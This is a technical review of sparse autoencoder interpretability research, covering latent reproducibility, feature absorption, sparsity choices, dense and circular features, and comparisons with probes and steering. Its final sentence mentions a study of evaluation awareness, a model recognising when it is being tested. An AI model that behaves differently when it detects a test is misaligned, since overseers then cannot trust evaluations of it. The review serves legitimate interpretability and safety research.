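If a model has one true set of features and autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the two autoencoders' latents, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

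In Pythia 160M, two dictionaries, each with about 33,000 latents, had 42% of their latents in common. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries, each with 131,000 latents, had only 30% in common. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary was unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10. Shared latents had higher scores on average, but a good description doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

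Bricken and colleagues found agreement between two separately trained *transformers*, which seems at first to contradict this. They matched each latent from one transformer with the latent from the other whose activity was most similar, and the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they compared the latents' activity instead of their weights, and allowed several latents to have the same match. Their dictionary was also much smaller and used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and in those trained with L1.

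Borobia and colleagues had found even less overlap between runs, 1–4%. But as they pruned the model, the overlap changed in nearly the same way for every pair of runs. So measurements of a whole dictionary can be repeatable even when most of its individual latents are not.

### What makes a latent repeatable?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared their individual latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had one with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. In their main experiment, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

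Removing stable latents did much more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less than half as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. This suggests that unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of spelling, while stable ones were more likely to respond to larger patterns of language.

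Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which automated scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, though many descriptions of the random model's latents still scored well. Both models processed the same text, so the stable latents in the trained one must depend on what GPT-2 had learned.

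Even unstable latents have some structure. Their directions lie mostly within a smaller region of the activation space, and different training runs find nearly the same region but learn different directions within it. To test this idea, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time. A latent corresponding to one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although separate runs learned overlapping planes. In such cases, it may be better to interpret the plane than any single latent.

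These experiments also give some direct evidence about sparsity. The table compares dictionaries of the same size trained on the same layer of GPT-2. All figures except the number of active latents are percentages.

| Design | Active latents | Variation captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
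| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 4.9 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

For TopK and the L1 design, sparser codes were more repeatable but captured less of the activations. Paulo and Belrose also found that allowing more active latents reduced the overlap between TopK dictionaries. For JumpReLU, the number of active latents made little difference. The choice of design mattered more than sparsity. With about 60 active latents, 81% of latents were stable under L1 and 52% under TopK. Yet TopK was by far the best at recovering the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, so the most repeatable dictionary isn't necessarily the most accurate.

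### Do latents describe the data or the model?

A model's activations depend on both the text and what the model does with it, so a dictionary learned from them can reflect either. Olshausen and Field found recognisable patterns by learning a dictionary directly from images, without a trained network, and Heap and colleagues found readable latents in untrained networks. If a description correctly predicts when a latent is active, the activations contain information about some property of the text, but the model may not have learned to represent that property and may not use it.

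Comparing trained models with random networks can show that learning mattered. Latents that respond to many different tokens in a meaningful pattern, and that reappear in other dictionaries, are much more common in trained models. But this does not show whether later layers use those latents. Finding the same latent in two trained models does not show this either, because both models learned from the same text.

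The best evidence about whether a model uses a latent comes from what happens after the layer that the dictionary describes. Bricken and colleagues point out that their autoencoder never had access to this part of the model. If a latent for Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely, the autoencoder can't have learned that agreement from its training objective. They also test latents' effects directly by removing them or holding them at a high value. The evidence is clearest in their one-layer model, where a latent affects the output almost directly. In a deeper model, later layers can change or cancel its effect, but interventions can still work. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a feature for aunts and uncles, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally".

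Some latents are informative about both the data and the model. Bricken and colleagues found several that respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responds mainly to single digits and makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, because the software that splits text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. This effect on the output shows that the model had learned a consequence of how its text was split.

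Another latent responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* that appears in citations, and predicts the full stop that comes next. It is active on about 1 in 5,000 tokens. The second transformer had a latent that was active in almost exactly the same places, with a correlation of 0.98, but the two latents' effects on the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. They agreed strongly only on the full stop. Their other effects were small and probably came from interference between features. Comparing only when the latents were active, or only their overall effects, would therefore have misled a researcher about how similar they were.

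## Why do some sparse dictionary units stay opaque or mislead?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately using few latents, not to make those latents match human concepts. The two goals are often compatible, but when they conflict, making a dictionary sparser can make its latents worse, even if their descriptions still look good.

### A latent that skips "short"

Suppose a language model represents "short" and "starts with S" as separate directions and adds them together whenever it reads "short". The most readable code would have two active latents, one for each direction. A sparser code uses a single latent that combines both directions and leaves the "starts with S" latent at zero. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this *feature absorption*. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", an exception that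 is hard to guess from the words that do activate it.

They also proved that absorption lowers an L1 penalty. Let *p* be the probability that an input has both the general feature and the specific one, and *q* the probability that it has only the general one. Let δ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, and the average sum of the two latents' activations is

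*p*(2 − δ) + *q*

With the toy experiment's values of *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.20, the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. In the proof, the combined direction can be longer than the others, which is not possible in many designs. But even if all directions have the same length, absorption still reduces the total activation for "short" from 2 to about 1.41.

In the toy experiment, an autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one. BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, did the same in a similar test. It limits how many latents can be active, so merging two latents leaves room for another.

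Chanin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B as it named the first letters of words. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the model's "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

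Removing that latent weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other. The researchers then took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction and found that removing the rest had no significant effect. So the latent that looked like a detector for one word also carried the spelling information.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for words whose first letter a simple classifier could read from the model's activations even though all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed partly in the letter's direction. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

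The true rate is probably higher, because this measure misses cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents absorb the feature together. In another toy experiment, the specific feature occasionally appeared without the general one, and the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 instead of to zero. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also scores partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

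In sparser dictionaries, latents that detect a word's first letter were usually right when active, but they missed many words starting with that letter. Automated descriptions can easily leave out these gaps because the usual tests compare passages that activate a latent with random passages, which seldom contain the missed words.

### When the specific concepts disappear

A specific concept can also vanish into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is the cheaper code. Suppose an input mentions *k* kinds of fruit, and each adds a shared "fruit" direction plus a detail of its own, of size α. Using one latent per fruit costs *k*λ, where λ is the penalty for each active latent, and leaves no error. Using a single fruit latent costs only λ but loses all the details, which adds an error of *k*α². The single latent is cheaper when

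λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

For three fruits with details of size 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above that, the autoencoder gains more from ignoring the differences between the fruits than it loses in accuracy. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

More often, a large dictionary breaks up general concepts. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) fitted dictionaries of several sizes to a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer responded to that name.

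A general concept can also disappear when its latent splits into narrower ones. A latent for punctuation, for example, may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these might still have an excellent description, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour.

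Matryoshka autoencoders reduce these problems by training nested dictionaries together. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first *m* latents, for several values of *m*:

Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for female words but none for "Lily". If the general latent didn't activate on "Lily", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that name badly. In a toy experiment, the Matryoshka design kept general latents active alongside specific ones, while in an ordinary autoencoder the specific latents absorbed the general ones. The Matryoshka design reconstructs activations slightly less accurately, which Bussmann and colleagues consider an acceptable tradeoff. But reducing absorption doesn't guarantee the right features. In artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka recovered fewer than a tenth of the known features.

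### How many latents should be active?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an L0 below the true number of active features makes the dictionary learn the wrong directions. But researchers often compare autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error at each L0, as if any sufficiently low L0 were acceptable.

A sparse dictionary can reconstruct data much better with a direction that mixes two features than with the correct directions, even though the mixed direction represents neither feature correctly. Suppose two features at right angles appear together in 80% of inputs, each appears alone in 10%, and the code may use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, the code has to leave out one feature whenever both appear, so the average squared error is 0.8. With a direction halfway between the two, the error is zero when both appear and 0.5 when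 only one does, so the average is 0.1.

In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, with two active on average. They started an autoencoder at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. If one feature tended to appear with the others, the others' latents gained some of its direction. If it tended to be absent when they were present, their latents gained a negative amount of its direction. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature's direction, because the two topics rarely appear together.

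A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Anyone choosing by this error would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce its error, so training won't stay at that dictionary.

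When L0, the number of active latents, was too low, all of the latents had mixed directions. Too high an L0 also led to mixed directions, but many latents remained correct. An autoencoder that started with too many active latents recovered when the researchers lowered the number during training, but one that started with too few did not recover fully when they raised it.

Nobody knows how many features are really active in a language model, so the right L0 (the average number of active latents) has to be estimated indirectly. One sign is how similar the latents' directions are, since latents that mix in the same features should point in more similar directions. In the toy model, the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents also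 worked best near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

This is weaker evidence than the toy results. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so they help rule out bad values more than they help find the best one. A single best value may not exist. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

### Do sparsity and reconstruction predict usefulness?

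*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight kinds of test. Good reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict good results on other tests. At low L0 (few active latents per input), Matryoshka reconstructed activations less accurately than several other designs, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight tests. The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction, but with more than 200 active latents it was the best at identifying a concept from a single latent.

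Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstructions and automated descriptions but more absorption, which someone who checked only the descriptions would have missed. Lowering L0 also increased absorption, though it often improved the descriptions.

The best L0 also depends on the task. The table gives approximate values from tests on Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Best L0 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a word's first letter, earlier layers | 25–50 | Chanin and colleagues |
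| Detecting a word's first letter, later layers | 50–100 | Chanin and colleagues |
| Changing the first letter the model names | 75–150 | Chanin and colleagues |
| Classifying text from a few latents | 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | above 400 | Karvonen and colleagues |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50–150 as a compromise between several uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who aim instead to recover the model's own features, favour a higher value.

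Some of the benchmark's tests have since proved unreliable. In one, researchers train a classifier that confuses two properties, such as gender and profession, then remove the latents for the unwanted property. Chanin tried this on artificial data and found that a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With some settings, scores on real models fell as training continued. A related test checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves the others intact. Its scores did not correlate with dictionary quality at the test's usual setting.

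Matryoshka's lead on absorption and text classification doesn't depend on either of these tests. Classifying text from a few latents was the most reliable measure Chanin examined, but its scores can also be too close to the maximum to distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder identified single artificial features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders.

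### Latents that are active much of the time

Many dictionaries contain *dense latents*, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. They are hard to describe from the passages that activate them, and some designers have added penalties to get rid of them, but they may still be useful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are artifacts of training.

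Sun and colleagues removed the directions covered by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense ones appeared as before. The dense latents must therefore come from the model's activations. This doesn't prove that the model uses them, so Sun and colleagues also looked for what these latents do.

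Some dense latents track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. A model always has a position to track, so there is no reason to expect this information to be sparse. Near the end of the model, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens beginning with a particular letter. Others help control how confident the model is in its prediction. Removing one of these changed the spread of probabilities over possible next tokens, but the change was much smaller when the researchers froze normalisation.

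Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since latents can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two of them to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair is easier to understand than either latent alone.

The latents in the strangest group have meanings that seem to depend on the text. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Activating either latent often moved the model's continuation towards the topic associated with that latent in the same passage. A language model judged which latent each continuation matched. For the 11 pairs that worked best, it judged at most about 5% of continuations unclear when it had examples from the same passage, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other passages.

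No fixed label would fit these latents, even if the model uses them consistently, perhaps to keep track of the current topic. But the researchers can't rule out that the latents have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. They explained less than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Features with more than one dimension

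An ordinary latent has one direction, and its activation measures how much of that direction is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent some concepts as circles, which don't fit this form.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. Two coordinates locate each day, and Sunday sits next to Monday. A sparse autoencoder can learn seven latents, one per day, with only one active at a time. The code is as sparse as possible, its reconstruction is perfect and every latent is easy to label. But the labels leave out the order of the days, which a model could use to work out what day comes three days after Friday. To see that order, a researcher has to compare the latents' directions, as with the features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in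 one plane.

Autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that some of this error may be nonlinear, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary. A larger dictionary should eventually capture rare features that didn't fit in a smaller one, but adding more directions might not be enough to capture nonlinear error.

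Researchers often sidestep this problem in experiments by adding the error back to the reconstruction, as Chanin and colleagues did in the spelling tests. Inserting the autoencoder then doesn't change the model's output, so researchers can measure the effect of one latent fairly. But the model still runs partly on activity that the dictionary doesn't explain.

### Is the sparser code a shorter explanation?

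One reason to want few active latents is that a short explanation is easier to follow. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that counting active latents is the wrong way to measure an explanation's length. They treat an explanation as a message from which someone could rebuild the activations, and prefer the shortest message that is accurate enough.

Such a message has to identify the active latents. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* latents from a dictionary of *n*, so specifying one choice takes log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits if all are equally likely. That is about 138 bits for 20 latents out of 1,000, and about 210 bits for 12 out of a million. The second code is sparser, but identifying its active latents takes more bits.

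The message must also include how active each latent is. At 8 bits per latent, the totals are 298 bits for the first code and 306 for the second. At 10 bits, they are 338 and 330, so the sparser code, which uses the larger dictionary, becomes shorter. But a reader also has to learn what that dictionary's million latents mean.

Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary of unlimited size has a separate latent for every possible activation. Only one latent would be active at a time, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the latents would be no easier to understand than the original activations.

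When Ayonrinde and Pearce tested their approach on handwritten digits, latents for substantial line segments gave the shortest descriptions, while latents for whole memorised digits and for tiny fragments gave longer ones. They also require that a reader be able to understand each latent separately. Absorption violates this requirement, because nobody can correctly interpret the "starts with S" latent without knowing about the latent for "short".

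Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can compare only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, which makes it hard to use for choosing the sparsity (L0) of a dictionary of a given size.

### Do latents beat simpler methods?

If a dictionary has found the concepts a model uses, its latents should help people detect those concepts or change the model's behaviour, but several comparisons in 2025 were discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers built on a few latents. According to Chanin's summary, these classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when labelled examples were scarce, some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. On a smaller scale, the spelling study also found that no dictionary's first-letter latents performed as well as a simple classifier trained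 on the model's activations.

Poor choices of sparsity may explain part of this gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that classifiers using latents improved as L0 rose towards 200, and Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka dictionaries also do better than standard ones. Neither result shows that latents outperform logistic regression. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents clearly beat single entries of the hidden state, but that is an easier comparison because nobody expects those entries to represent concepts.

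A stronger defence of dictionaries is that they might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, whereas logistic regression needs someone to choose a concept and label examples of it. These comparisons all use concepts researchers already had in mind, so they can't measure that advantage.

Latents have also done poorly at *steering*, which means changing a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that steering with latents worked less well than prompting the model or steering with *difference in means*. That method takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction.

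Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that too low an L0 is partly to blame. If a latent for dogs also contains some of the directions for cats and birds, increasing it pushes the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary text. They haven't tested this explanation directly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) blame the choice of latents.

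The spelling study suggests that even well-chosen latents work better for some words than for others. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the one for a different letter. In the best dictionaries, this often changed the letter the model named. But the effect varied widely around the average, with some words changing completely and others not at all.

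Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar trouble with a classification task relevant to safety. In the title of its 2025 report, the team announced that it was "deprioritising SAE research". Neel Nanda, a member of the team, had also worked on Matryoshka autoencoders, whose developers were more hopeful. They argued that a simple change to training had reduced a failure that people had thought fundamental, so other problems might also be easier to solve than they seemed.

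Nanda's team has since moved towards what Nanda calls pragmatic interpretability. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes using measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models to choose what to work on. One influence Nanda names is a study by Anthropic's interpretability researchers of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested.
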